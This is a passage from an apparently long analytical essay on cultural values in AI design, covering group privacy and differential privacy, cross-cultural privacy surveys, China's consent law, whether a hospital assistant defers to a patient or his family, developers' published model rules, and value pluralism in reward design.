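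Basu, a legal scholar at Leeds, argues that every culture has forms of privacy, and nothing above suggests that collectivist societies are an exception. A designer's harder task is to work out which boundary people want a system to protect.

### Three meanings of "collective privacy"

Writers use "collective privacy" for three arrangements that can conflict. The table applies them to a woman in the village who has hepatitis B.

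| Meaning | Who decides | Who gets the information | What she may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| A group's claim against outsiders | The village or its representatives | Villagers, but not employers, insurers or researchers | The freedom to share data that also describe her neighbours |
| A family's shared control | Her relatives together | The family, but nobody outside it | The ability to keep a secret from her relatives |
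| Surrender of personal privacy for a public good | Usually the state | Officials who fight the disease | Confidentiality towards officials |

A ministry that demands named records to stop an outbreak and a village council that refuses to hand them over could both call themselves collectivist, since the ministry appeals to the common good and the council to the community. Software that pooled a family's health records would satisfy neither, and it might keep a woman in that family from getting tested. An instruction to give an AI system "collectivist privacy settings" is therefore too vague to follow until someone specifies which group to protect and who counts as an outsider.

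### What differential privacy protects

The difference between protecting a person and protecting a group has an exact form in differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and three colleagues introduced in 2006. It is a mathematical guarantee that a published result barely depends on any one person's data. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one person's record, and let M be a method that adds random noise before it publishes a result. M satisfies the guarantee with parameter ε (epsilon) if, for every set of possible results S:

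Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

At ε = 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. A smaller ε gives stronger protection and needs more noise.

One person can change the true count by at most 1, so the standard method adds noise from a Laplace distribution, a sharply peaked bell shape, with a standard deviation of √2/ε, or about 14 at ε = 0.1. The ministry would publish 60 plus or minus roughly 14, and the published rate would lie between 23% and 37% about three times in four.

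This protects each villager very well. Suppose a cousin already knows the status of the other 199 people and thinks the woman is equally likely to be ill or well. After he sees the published figure, his estimate of the probability that she is ill can only be between 47.5% and 52.5%.

The employer, by contrast, knew nothing about the village and assumed that about 5% of its people had hepatitis B, as elsewhere. He now assumes that about 30% do, and he applies that rate to the woman. The guarantee still holds, because he would have learned almost the same thing without her record. Refusing to take part would therefore not have helped her. Even if 40 villagers who resembled the rest had refused, the published rate would still be 30%, give or take 9 points instead of 7.

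Changing one person's record can multiply the probability of a result by at most e^ε, so changing k records one at a time can multiply it by at most e^(kε). A method that protects one person at ε therefore protects a group of k people only at kε. To protect the whole group at ε, the ministry has to multiply the noise by k.

| Whom the guarantee covers | Factor e^(kε) with the original noise | Noise needed to keep ε = 0.1 (standard deviation) | Resulting error in the village's rate |
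|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 1.11 | 14 | 7 points |
| A household of five | 1.65 | 71 | 35 points |
| All 200 villagers | About 485 million | 2,828 | 1,414 points |

With 200 times the noise, the ministry could easily publish a figure of minus 1,500 sick villagers. The count has to be useless, because any figure that revealed the village's rate would break the guarantee. In a count for a province of two million people, the same noise would shift the rate by only 0.14 points. Differential privacy can hide a village within a provincial statistic, but it cannot hide the group that the statistic is about.

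Repeated publication reveals more about the village. If the number of sick people stays at 60 and the ministry publishes a fresh count each month for ten months, anyone can average the ten counts and estimate the village's rate to within about 2 percentage points. Each villager's privacy guarantee also weakens, because the limit on total privacy loss rises from 0.1 to 1.

AI developers face the same limit when they train a model with differential privacy, usually by capping how much each example can change the model's internal numbers and then adding noise. The trained model is unlikely to repeat one patient's record. But it may well learn that an address in this village predicts hepatitis B, because 60 records share that pattern and the developers trained the model to learn patterns common to many records.

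### Other ways to protect a group

The simplest protection is to publish less. The ministry could suppress figures for small places, or merge 20 villages into a district of 4,000 people. If 5% of people in the other villages are ill, the district's rate would be about 6%, and the employer would have no reason to single anyone out. But a charity with vaccines to distribute would not know which village to take them to.

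Community consent leaves the choice to those who bear the consequences. The villagers might accept publication in exchange for a vaccination programme, which is close to the CARE principles' idea of collective benefit. But if a council of elders decides for the village, it could approve a study that most women there oppose, or forbid one that they want. Requiring consent from both the council and each participant prevents the council from enrolling anyone without their agreement, but it still lets the council block people who want to take part.

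Limits on use follow Nissenbaum's reasoning more closely. The ministry keeps the exact figure and lets approved health workers see it, while the law forbids employers and insurers to act on it. This preserves the benefit of the data and also protects groups that have no council. But it depends on enforcement, which is difficult because employers need not explain why they preferred another applicant. For the village, the best arrangement probably combines noise to protect each patient, restricted access to the village's figure, and a ban on using the figure against residents, because none of these measures can replace the others.

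### Do people in collectivist countries care less about privacy?

*A Cross-Cultural Perspective on the Privacy Calculus* (Trepte, Reinecke and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known evidence against the common stereotype that collectivists don't mind giving up their data. The researchers surveyed 740 people in Germany, 489 in the United States, 165 in China, 89 in the Netherlands and 67 in Britain to study how people weigh the risks and rewards of disclosing things on social networks. People from collectivist cultures cared more about the social rewards. They also gave more weight to privacy risks, which the researchers think may be a way to safeguard the group. But China was the only one of the five countries that Hofstede's scores class as collectivist, so the finding rests on 165 people and could reflect anything else that sets Chinese social networks apart, including censorship.

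In a larger study, *Cross-Cultural Privacy Prediction*, Li, Kobsa and colleagues (2017) showed 9,625 people in eight countries six short scenarios each, drawn from a pool of 192, in which an organisation collected personal data, and asked whether this was acceptable. They then tested how well a computer model could predict the answers. Using demographics alone, the model was right 74.5% of the time, about what it would score by always giving the more common answer. Further information, including about culture, improved its accuracy only slightly. Adding people's attitudes and the details of the scenario raised it to 76.2%, and adding Hofstede's cultural dimensions raised it to 76.8%.

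The table shows how much three kinds of benefit raised the odds that people would accept data collection, compared with no benefit, as estimated from the countries' individualism scores.

| Benefit | United States | India | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits the community | +24% | +79% | +128% |
| Saves me time or money | +58% | +105% | +142% |
| Gives me something unique or compelling | +58% | +110% | +153% |

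A benefit to the community counted for much more in China than in the United States, as the stereotype predicts. Personal benefits also counted for much more in China, where they influenced people slightly more than the communal one did. This seems to reflect a greater readiness to trade data for something in return more than self-sacrifice. Compared with collection by a provider of free services, collection by the government raised the odds of acceptance by 24% in China and lowered them by 2% in the United States. The largest difference between the countries bears directly on AI. When an organisation would use the data to make decisions for people autonomously, instead of as they had agreed, the odds of acceptance fell by 89% in the United States and by 51% in China.

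Li and colleagues also list contradictory earlier studies, including one that linked individualism with more concern about privacy and one that linked it with less. A later experiment found no clear link. Gerdon (2024), in *Attitudes on Data Use for Public Benefit*, asked 1,682 people in Germany, Spain and Britain in December 2022 to rate how appropriate it would be to use various data for research or public planning. The scenarios varied in the type of data, who received them, and whether people had to opt in, could opt out, or left the decision to an independent ethics board with a right to opt out. People in all three countries distinguished little between opting in and opting out, and the British were the most accepting of data use overall. If individualists want more control, the British should instead have insisted on opting in, because Britain scores highest of the three on Hofstede's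 individualism scale and Spain lowest. All three countries are European, so the study can't show whether the same pattern holds between more distant cultures.

### COVID-19 apps in Germany, the United States and China

The pandemic tested whether people would give up personal privacy for a public good. In *Apps Against the Spread*, Utz, Becker and colleagues (2020) surveyed about 1,000 people each in Germany, the United States and China between June and August 2020. Each participant read about ten invented apps, which varied in their purpose, what data they collected, who received the data and how long the recipient kept it. On a scale from 1 to 7, average willingness to use the apps was 3.25 in Germany, 3.12 in the United States and 5.27 in China. In *Covid-19 contact tracing apps*, Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla report a similar gap from a separate survey of more than 2,000 people per country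 in June 2020. In that survey, 80% of Chinese participants, 41% of Germans and 39% of Americans found tracing apps acceptable.

The Chinese participants' answers to direct questions suggest that they did not care less about privacy. Utz and colleagues measured three kinds of privacy concern on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Concern | Germany | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over one's data | 6.16 | 5.51 | 5.46 |
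| Knowing how organisations use data | 5.43 | 6.04 | 5.69 |
| How much data organisations collect | 5.68 | 5.64 | 5.32 |

The Chinese scores are only slightly below the American ones, but willingness to use the apps differs by more than two points. Chinese participants who cared more about control were more willing to use the apps. Telling people that an app could identify them reduced acceptance in Germany and the United States and slightly increased it in China. *52 Weeks Later* (2023) repeated the survey in Germany and the United States until summer 2021 and again found that collecting identifying data made the apps less acceptable there.

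Sending the data to private companies lowered acceptance of the apps in China, Germany and the United States, but sending them to the police lowered it only in Germany and the United States. Participants also described the drawbacks of such apps in their own words. Of 738 answers from China, 179 mentioned privacy and one mentioned government surveillance. Of 726 answers from Germany, 292 mentioned privacy and 174 mentioned surveillance. Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla also found that Chinese respondents distrusted technology companies on privacy but accepted government use.

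Trust in the government predicts acceptance in all three countries, and 78% of the Chinese respondents said they trusted the government's institutions "a lot", compared with 20% of Germans and 8% of Americans. These results may reflect a collectivist bargain, in which people trade personal privacy for public health under a government they trust. However, Kostka and Habich-Sobiegalla discount the Chinese figure somewhat because of self-censorship, and the same caution applies to the single answer about surveillance.

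Circumstances also explain part of the gap. About 60% of the Chinese participants in the study by Utz and colleagues already used such an app, compared with 4% of the Germans and 7% of the Americans. People in China needed a green code on their phones to enter a shopping centre, so the app was practically compulsory, and using it gave them back some freedom of movement. A person who accepts an app on these terms may be putting the community first, or may only want to be able to enter a shopping centre. The Chinese sample was also younger, with half its members aged 18 to 35, compared with a quarter of the German sample and a fifth of the American one.

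### Attitudes to AI and privacy

Newer studies of AI also fit the stereotype poorly. *From Access to Realized Affordances* (2026) compared the worries of Chinese, Japanese and Mongolian university students about generative AI. Privacy and accuracy were more prominent worries among the Chinese students, while the Japanese worried more about losing the habit of independent thought and the Mongolians about poor answers in their own language. The study covers only students and describes differences in emphasis, but it gives no sign that the Chinese students were indifferent to privacy. *From Chatbots to Confidants* (2026) asked people in seven countries about chatbots for mental wellbeing. British and American participants viewed the chatbots' privacy most favourably and Dutch participants usually viewed it least favourably, although Hofstede scored all three countries as strongly individualist.

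A developer also can't rely on asking a language model what people in a given country would consider private. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, compared four models' estimates with people's ratings of 150 everyday situations in 90 societies. The models severely underestimated how much societies differ, and prompting them in the local language improved their estimates only modestly. The situations covered everyday behaviour in general rather than data privacy, so the models' errors about privacy could be smaller or larger.

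### China's consent rules

Chinese law appears to value personal privacy. The Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 1 November 2021, restricts how companies use personal data rather than letting them use it freely for the common good. Consent is the main ground on which a company may handle personal data, and it must be informed, voluntary and explicit. People can withdraw consent, and a company may not refuse to serve someone who declines unless it needs the data to provide the service. For sensitive data, including medical records, biometrics, religious beliefs and a person's movements, the company needs separate consent, which it can't obtain through general terms and conditions. China's national standard for generative AI applies the consent rule to training data.

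The Chinese law is stricter than the European Union's in one respect, because it has no general provision that lets companies process some data without consent when their legitimate interest outweighs the person's. The United States had no comparable federal law when China's took effect. On paper, then, a user in Chengdu has more of the control that Westin described than a user in Chicago.

The state's role appears in the law's exceptions. A company or agency can use personal data without consent to carry out a legal duty or respond to a public health emergency, and the emergency exception covers the pandemic apps. The law applies to government bodies, but they can act under their own legal powers and don't have to inform people if doing so would obstruct their work. Close relatives may also see, correct or delete a dead person's data for their own legitimate reasons, unless that person arranged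 otherwise.

The law therefore gives individuals strong rights against companies and weak ones against the government. This matches what the survey respondents said they wanted, but it also suits a government that wants to control powerful technology companies and keep its own access to data, so the match doesn't show whether the attitudes or the law came first. A developer shouldn't infer Chinese attitudes to privacy from either the law's consent rules or its exceptions.

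Neither side of the law does much to protect the village of 200. Like European law, it defines personal information as information about an identified or identifiable person and excludes anonymised data. Neither law covers a properly anonymised total of 60 sick villagers, so the employer in the town may read it.

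## Should an assistant defer to the individual or to the family?

A man is being treated for cancer, and his daughter asks the hospital's chat assistant to discuss his prognosis with the family but not with him. She may be shielding him from a burden, as her relatives expect of her, or taking over a decision he would want to make himself. Privacy rules limit who sees his test results, but they do not determine who should decide about his treatment. That depends on whether autonomy is understood as belonging to the patient alone or to the patient together with his family.

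### Autonomy and other people

Western medical ethicists most often consider people autonomous when they can think about what they want, decide for their own reasons, and act without force, deception or manipulation. Doctors put this into practice through informed consent. They explain the options to an adult who can understand them, and the patient can accept or refuse treatment even if everyone else thinks the choice is foolish. A choice made for the sake of others can be just as autonomous as one made for oneself. For example, a man might refuse an expensive drug so that his grandchildren can afford university.

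In *Relational Autonomy* (2000), the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected feminist criticism of this view. People learn from parents, teachers and friends how to reflect and choose, and they can lose confidence in their own judgement if those around them belittle or isolate them. Some relational theorists go further and count certain relationships as part of autonomy itself. For them, a wife would lack autonomy if her husband could overrule her whenever he liked, even if he never did.

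The relational account of autonomy is still about how well a person can govern his own life, and it gives his family a role because they affect this. If a father can only take in bad news by talking it over with his daughter, an assistant that insisted on speaking to him alone might weaken the autonomy it was supposed to respect. A daughter who controls everything he hears also weakens it.

Ubuntu departs further from individualism. Mhlambi (2020), in *From Rationality to Relationality*, applied it to AI and argued that the harms of automated decision-making are violations of personhood, which Ubuntu grounds in relationships. Wright (2020), in *Research summary*, explains that for Mhlambi, people maintain personhood through how they treat their community, whereas Western thought based it on rationality, which each human possesses alone. In this view, people are free to act well or badly,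 and they can lose or regain personhood depending on whether they serve social progress, social harmony and human dignity. Mhlambi and Tiribelli (2023), in *Decolonizing AI Ethics*, later used Ubuntu and relational autonomy to argue that AI ethics defines autonomy too narrowly and so overlooks many ways AI can violate it.

*Beyond the Algorithm* gives the example of a medical system that correctly identifies a patient's risk and recommends a well-tested treatment, but does not consider family obligations, religious commitments or whether the patient could keep to the treatment. From an Ubuntu perspective, the quality of the recommendation also depends on whether it supports the relationships that make care possible.

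This gives the hospital's assistant a reason to care about the daughter but no clear instruction. Social harmony might favour doing as she asks, while human dignity might favour telling her father. The University of Cape Town's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025) similarly criticises much of the literature for affirming care, solidarity and harmony but often failing to show how Ubuntu would change an actual decision.

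### The family as the one who decides

Ruiping Fan, a philosopher in Hong Kong, gave a more definite answer in *Self-Determination vs. Family-Determination* (1997). He argued that the Western and East Asian principles of autonomy don't share even abstract content, while most bioethicists at the time thought that countries merely applied one universal principle differently. Under the Western principle, patients have the final say, they judge for themselves what is good for them, and independence is valuable. Under the East Asian principle, the patient and family have the final say as a single unit, they can understand together what is objectively good for the patient, and harmonious dependence is valuable. On this second view, the daughter belongs to the unit that makes her father's decision, so she isn't interfering as an outsider.

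Ho Chuen Kwan disputes both Fan's reading of Confucianism and its suitability for modern life. Kwan interprets Confucian harmony as peaceful cooperation between people with different moral personalities, so it doesn't require a family to agree. Under Confucian teachings, people should also do what they believe is right, which may differ from what their relatives want. A right to decide for oneself doesn't cut anyone off from their family either, since a man can make the final decision about his treatment and still discuss it with his children.

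In *Which Confucianism?*, Fan replied that Kwan was reading liberal individualism into the tradition. Fan described family determination as a middle way in which both the individual and the family have moral authority, and either can veto a decision about an important individual matter. This rules out both domination by parents and decisions by the individual alone. Fan conceded that the classical texts don't state this idea directly, but argued that the importance they give to the family supports it.

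If the family vetoes telling the father and he vetoes secrecy, the outcome depends on whether the hospital treats disclosure or secrecy as the default. He also can't veto a secret he doesn't know about. His veto is useful only if someone asks him how much he wants to know before his relatives decide, so even Fan's version seems to require more than the daughter's word.

Taiwan's Patient Right to Autonomy Act, in force since 2019, is a compromise that gives the family a part in the discussion but leaves the decision to the patient. *On Taiwan Patient Right to Autonomy Act* lists the law's three main aims as respect for patients' decisions, a right to a good death, and better relations between patients and doctors. Doctors must inform the patient, and may also inform relatives if the patient doesn't object. People who want to record their end-of-life wishes must first attend a consultation,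 normally with at least one close relative present. A developer who assumed that every society with Confucian traditions prefers Fan's rule would be wrong about Taiwanese law.

### What people want from AI

Philosophers' accounts of a tradition don't show what its members want from a machine. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a preliminary survey of 131 European Americans, 121 African Americans and 121 Chinese people. Participants chose among seven pictures in which arrows of different sizes showed how much a person and their environment, including other people and social norms, should influence each other. On a scale where 7 meant that the person strongly influences the environment, the averages were 4.47 for European Americans, 4.20 for African Americans and 3.62 for Chinese participants.

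The main study had 127 European American, 105 African American and 116 Chinese participants. Each read about one of six imaginary future AI systems, such as one that manages a home, one that helps people learn or one that monitors endangered species. They then rated how important it is for people to control what the AI does and to feel connected to it. They also chose one description from each of nine pairs, such as an AI with emotions or one without. The option that gave the AI more capacity to influence people scored 2, and the other scored 1.

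| Measure | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese | Variation explained by group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of control (1–5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Importance of connection (1–5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| Preferred capacity to influence (1–2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

The groups differed much more over connection than over control. The Chinese participants' average for control was still well above the middle of the scale, so they didn't want to give control up. African Americans resembled European Americans on control and fell between the other two groups on the other measures. The largest gaps were in the individual choices. About 82% of the Chinese participants wanted an AI with feelings, compared with 24% of the European Americans, and 59% of the Chinese participants wanted one that needs care from people as well as providing it, compared with 17% of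 the European Americans.

The Chinese participants gave the highest ratings for connection and the lowest for control, so a general habit of agreeing with survey questions can't explain these results. They were younger than the European Americans, however (32 on average, compared with 40), and more of them were men (70%, compared with 46%). The differences in ratings remained when Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. The study measured control and connection with a single question each, and stated preferences may not predict how people behave with a real system.

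Later research supports the finding on connection. Dunigan Folk, Chenxi Wu and Steven Heine reported in 2025 that people in China and Japan were more favourable than Americans to social relationships with chatbots. Their study didn't repeat Ge's experiment or test the smaller difference over control.

For the hospital, the more serious limit is that Ge and colleagues asked about people's control over AI, but not which people should have it. Someone who wants an assistant to take part in social situations, as 66% of the Chinese participants did, might welcome one that joins a family's conversation about an illness. That doesn't mean they would want it to keep a secret from them at their daughter's request.

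### The father's prognosis

The developers of the hospital's assistant could design it to follow whoever is typing, the patient's own wishes, or the family's joint decision. The table shows how it would handle the daughter's request under each of these three objectives.

| Situation | Follow the person typing | Follow the patient's wishes | Follow the family's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to hear everything himself | Talk to her and not to him | Talk to him, and to her if he agrees | Keep it from him if the family so decides |
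| He wants to leave it to his family | Talk to her and not to him | Talk to the family | Talk to the family |
| Nobody knows what he wants | Talk to her and not to him | Ask him | Ask the relatives and, on Fan's later version, him |
| His son wants him to know | Obey whichever of them is typing | Ask him | Wait until the family agrees |
| He can no longer understand | Talk to her | Follow his earlier wishes or the person he chose to speak for him | Let the family decide |

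An assistant with the first objective does what its current user asks. Because that user is a family member here, this can be mistaken for respect for the family. But if the son asks the assistant an hour later to tell their father, it will do that too, and if the father asks, it will answer him. The result depends on who uses the assistant first, which neither an individualist nor a collectivist has any reason to want.

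The other two objectives give the same result when the father wants his family to handle everything, so an observer who saw only that conversation could not tell which one the developers had chosen. The objectives conflict most sharply when he wants to know the truth and his relatives want to keep it from him. If he asks whether he is dying, an assistant that follows the family's wishes has to evade the question or lie. One that follows his wishes would answer, or bring in a doctor who can. It would do so even if he had earlier asked his daughter to handle everything, because his question suggests that he has changed his mind.

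Asking the father first distinguishes the first two situations without forcing the news on him. A nurse or the assistant could say that some patients like to hear everything about their illness while others prefer the staff to talk to their family, and ask which he would like. The ethicist Benjamin Freedman recommended this kind of approach in 1993 and called it "offering the truth". The father can also choose something in between, such as hearing about his treatment but not how many months he is likely to live.

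Asking people what they want improves more on guessing from their background when people within a group differ more. A 1995 survey of 800 older people in Los Angeles, by Leslie Blackhall and colleagues, found that 35% of the Korean Americans and 69% of the European Americans thought doctors should tell patients about a terminal prognosis. If people want for themselves what they recommend for patients in general, a hospital that followed the majority in each group would withhold the prognosis from the 35% of Korean American patients who wanted to hear it and give it to the 31% of European American patients who did not. Asking each patient could avoid most of both errors, although the survey does show a real difference between the groups.

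Asking the question carries risks. If staff ask it only when the news is bad, patients can guess the news from being asked, so the hospital should ask every patient on admission. If the daughter is in the room, her father may say what he thinks she wants to hear. Some families think that any talk of death harms a sick person, and they would object even to a routine question. They would have to accept that risk so that other patients aren't kept in ignorance against their will.

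### What the companies tell their models

A hospital is likely to build its assistant on a general model, whose developer has already written rules about whom to obey. OpenAI published the current version of its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants its models to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover a situation, and that it has organised the rules around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Care includes attending to the circumstances of those affected and following relevant social and professional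 norms.

In the daughter's conversation, she is the user, the hospital is the business whose instructions normally come before hers, and her father is one of "those affected". Faithfulness to her intent is a reason to do as she asks. The other values are reasons to involve her father, except that local norms may be a reason to do as she asks, because doctors' customs about telling patients vary by country. In March 2026, OpenAI gave respect for human autonomy as a reason for having models follow people's instructions instead of their own view of what is good for society. That reason is weaker when one person's instruction limits what another can choose.

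Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases.

In January 2026, Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* states that it plays a crucial role in training. The Decoder cites a passage telling Claude to assume that users are intelligent adults who can judge what is good for them. The constitution also asks Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives, and to care about their long-term wellbeing without being paternalistic.

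In the constitution, "principals" are those whose instructions Claude should weigh: Anthropic, the businesses that build on its models, and users. When the daughter is the user, her father is not a principal, but Claude should still consider his interests. It should also be honest with everyone it talks to, which rules out white lies and deliberately misleading half-truths. So if the father later asked the same assistant about his illness, Claude could decline to answer and refer him to his doctor, but it could not tell him that he was getting better. Anthropic can also issue more specific guidelines, for instance on medical advice, as long as they don't conflict with the constitution.

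Both companies start from the person in the conversation, and neither gives families any authority simply because they are families. This fits with measurements showing that models' advice about private life leans individualist, though it may not be the cause. A hospital can change this default by instructing its assistant to check a patient's recorded wishes before discussing a prognosis with anyone. The hospital's instructions normally outrank the daughter's, so the hospital will often have more influence than the model's developer over whom the assistant defers to.

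### When "the family" means its most powerful member

A hospital that chose the family's joint decision as its objective would face a well-known objection to giving communities authority over their members. In *Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?* (1997), the political philosopher Susan Moller Okin observed that the customs minorities want to preserve often concern marriage, divorce, children and inheritance, and so affect women and girls most. A community's older men usually speak for it, so a state that gives the community more power over family life may give men more power over women.

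An assistant could repeat the mistake in a single household. Suppose a widowed mother is the patient, and her eldest son tells the assistant that the family has decided to stop treatment and not to tell her. The assistant can't tell from his message whether his sisters agree or he decided alone, perhaps because he stands to inherit the house. Relational theories don't remove this danger. *Violence and Nonviolence* (2024) describes relational autonomy in African societies organised around Ubuntu as a double-edged sword, even though one of its central aims is to protect people from violence and abusive relationships.

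One reply to Okin, from Kukathas, is that communities should be allowed to live by their own rules as long as members are free to leave. Okin answered that those with the most reason to leave are often the least able to, because families may have given girls less schooling, married them early and taught them that leaving is shameful. A woman who leaves can also lose every relationship she has. Someone who turns off a family setting in an app loses much less, but the option helps only if relatives can't see that it was used. It also doesn't help a father whose daughter holds his phone, because he can't change the settings himself.

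Others reply that communities can reform themselves. The legal scholar Azizah al-Hibri objected to Okin that Muslim women were already arguing for their rights from within their own tradition. Kwan's dispute with Fan is a similar reform argument, since both appeal to Confucian teachings. Taiwan's law strengthened the patient's position while keeping relatives involved. An assistant could help such reformers by explaining that members of a tradition disagree, but would hinder them by presenting the elders' opinion as "what your culture believes".

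For a designer, the most useful reply is that individual choice can include choosing duty. A father who asks his daughter to handle everything and a woman who turns down a job abroad to look after her parents have both made decisions, and an assistant that follows their wishes will support both. Okin's worry still applies if they chose under pressure, or if they learned in childhood never to want anything else. But overruling them for that reason would replace the family's authority with the developer's. A more modest test, based on relational accounts, is whether the woman knew about the alternatives, could talk to someone outside the family, and could have said no without losing her home. An assistant can offer her information and a private conversation without telling her what to want.

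Fan could object that this reply still treats the individual as the final authority, since the family decides only if the patient lets it. That is correct, so following the patient's wishes is not neutral between the two principles. It is still the better default for a hospital that treats many kinds of families. A patient who wants his children to decide only has to say so once, but if the family decides from the start, a patient who wants to know the truth may never learn that there is anything to ask about.

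## Can one objective rank values that have no common scale?

When a hospital chooses whether the patient or the family decides, it trades off the patient's independence against the family's unity. If a single scale measured both, a developer could work out which loss was smaller. The political philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued that no such scale exists for the things people value most. If he was right, a system that maximises one number will sometimes rank options that have no true ranking. Companies also have to combine the views of many people, and majority votes can contradict one another even when each voter's preferences are consistent.

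### Monism, pluralism and relativism

Berlin opposed a view he called monism. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) describes its simplest form, in which a single value such as happiness explains the value of everything else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Isaiah Berlin* summarises Berlin's broader version as the claims that every genuine question has exactly one true answer, that there is a dependable way to find it, and that all the true answers fit together.

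Suppose a city bans a protest march the day after a religious riot. For a monist who values only happiness, the ban is right if it prevents more unhappiness than it causes, and the marchers lose the same kind of thing that their neighbours gain. Berlin thought that liberty and public order are separate values, so the ban may be right and still take something from the marchers that other people's safety does not replace. "We are doomed to choose, and every choice may entail an irreparable loss," he wrote in *The Pursuit of the Ideal*. He thought such conflicts come from the values themselves, so better planning can make the conflicts rarer but cannot end them.

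This view, value pluralism, is a claim about how many basic values there are. It differs from relativism, which holds that a moral judgement is true or false only relative to a culture or standpoint. A pluralist could believe that all cultures share the same ten basic values, and a relativist could believe that each culture has one supreme value. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* conflates the two when it describes pluralism as recognising that values are "culturally relative". A developer who made the same mistake might give each government the filter it asked for and call the result pluralist. The conflicts Berlin describes also occur within a culture, and often within one person, such as a shopkeeper who wants to criticise the mayor but also wants to protect his shop from retaliation.

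Pluralists can still judge some practices and policies to be wrong. Berlin believed that all societies share a basic sense of good and evil, which is why people from very different cultures can agree that slavery is wrong. He also held that the first public duty is to avoid extremes of suffering. Pluralists can also reject some policies without weighing liberty against public order. For example, a filter that removes harmless jokes without making anyone safer reduces liberty and adds nothing to public order.

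Critics have nevertheless accused Berlin of relativism since the 1960s. He replied that a relativist treats morality like a preference for black or white coffee, which people who don't share it cannot understand. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, someone who takes milk can easily understand someone who doesn't. His better defence is that certain values are good for people because of human nature. But he sometimes wrote instead as though values are objective simply because people pursue them, which would make a ruler's love of domination an objective value too.

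Berlin thought that pluralism supports liberty, because people who face conflicts between real values will want to choose for themselves. The political philosopher John Gray disagreed, arguing that if liberty is one value among several, no theory can require every society to put it first. Gray seems right that pluralism alone doesn't favour an open platform over an orderly one. Berlin's argument also needs the premise that making one's own choices is central to being a moral agent, which a committed collectivist may not accept.

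### A small improvement that settles nothing

Values are incommensurable when they have no common scale. The usual argument that such values exist comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who imagined a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly better legal career would beat the musical one, but that seems wrong too. Ruth Chang, another philosopher, named this the small-improvement argument, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out its general form. It applies to whole societies as well as careers:

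1. Neither an open order, in which platforms carry almost all speech, nor a stable order, in which they remove whatever might cause unrest, is better than the other.
2. An open order with a faster appeals process is better than the original open order.
3. The improved open order is still not better than the stable one.
4. So the original open order and the stable order are not equally good either.

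A developer cannot represent these judgements by giving each order a single score. Since neither of the first two orders is better, their scores must be equal. The improved open order must score higher than the original open order, so it must also score higher than the stable order, which contradicts the third step.

A reward in AI training is a single number of this kind. If a developer rewarded the two orders equally, a trivial improvement to an appeals form would make the system abandon a country's whole approach to speech. Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) expected this method to suit theories that also maximise a total, such as utilitarianism, better than theories built on rights or on having enough of each good.

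Giving each policy two numbers works better than giving it one. The table below shows the scores for the open and restrictive policies from the earlier example. If any weight on cohesion from 0.25 to 1 is reasonable, we can count one policy as better only if its total is higher at every weight in that range.

| Policy | Individual benefits | Cohesion | Total at weight 0.25 | Total at weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
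| Open | 100 | 40 | 110 | 140 |
| Open, with faster appeals | 102 | 40 | 112 | 142 |
| Open, with far greater benefits | 112 | 40 | 122 | 152 |
| Restrictive | 90 | 60 | 105 | 150 |

Faster appeals improve the open policy, but the restrictive policy still ranks higher at a weight of 1. A much larger improvement puts the open policy ahead at both ends of the range of weights. So a large enough difference can determine which option ranks higher, even without an exact exchange rate between two values.

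Raz also argued that some relationships depend on refusing to trade them for money. Most people would be indignant if offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, and he thought that someone who saw only a price to negotiate would not be capable of that kind of companionship. Chang objected that this makes incommensurability depend on social conventions. The objection is useful to a designer because societies may differ in what they refuse to put a price on. One society may refuse to price a vote, and another may refuse to price a parent's last months at home. A system that gave both a finite weight would misrepresent both societies.

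### Is the comparison only vague?

Some philosophers reply that one order is better and we just don't know enough to tell which. That is sometimes true, and better evidence about what causes riots would settle some disputes over content moderation. But a person could know exactly how both careers in Raz's example would turn out and still be unable to rank them.

John Broome and others think the comparison is vague. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't help, because the word "bald" has no sharp boundary. "Better" may be vague in the same way. This reply is simple, since everyone already accepts that words are vague. Broome also argued that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability, but his argument relies on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples. The dispute makes little practical difference to a developer,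 because even if the comparison is vague, a reward that scores the open order at 71 and the stable one at 70 is more precise than the values it represents.

Chang argues that the options are comparable in a fourth way, besides better, worse or equal, which she calls being "on a par". Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative, yet it would be odd to call them exactly equal. To show that they are comparable, she imagines a series of sculptors starting with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the last, until one is plainly less creative than Mozart. She argues that one small step down can't make comparable things incomparable, so Michelangelo must be comparable to Mozart too. The same argument applies to governments. A stable government could get slightly harsher each year until it jailed every critic, at which point an open one would clearly be better. The argument's weakness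 is that many small steps can add up to a large change, just as losing one hair at a time can leave someone bald.

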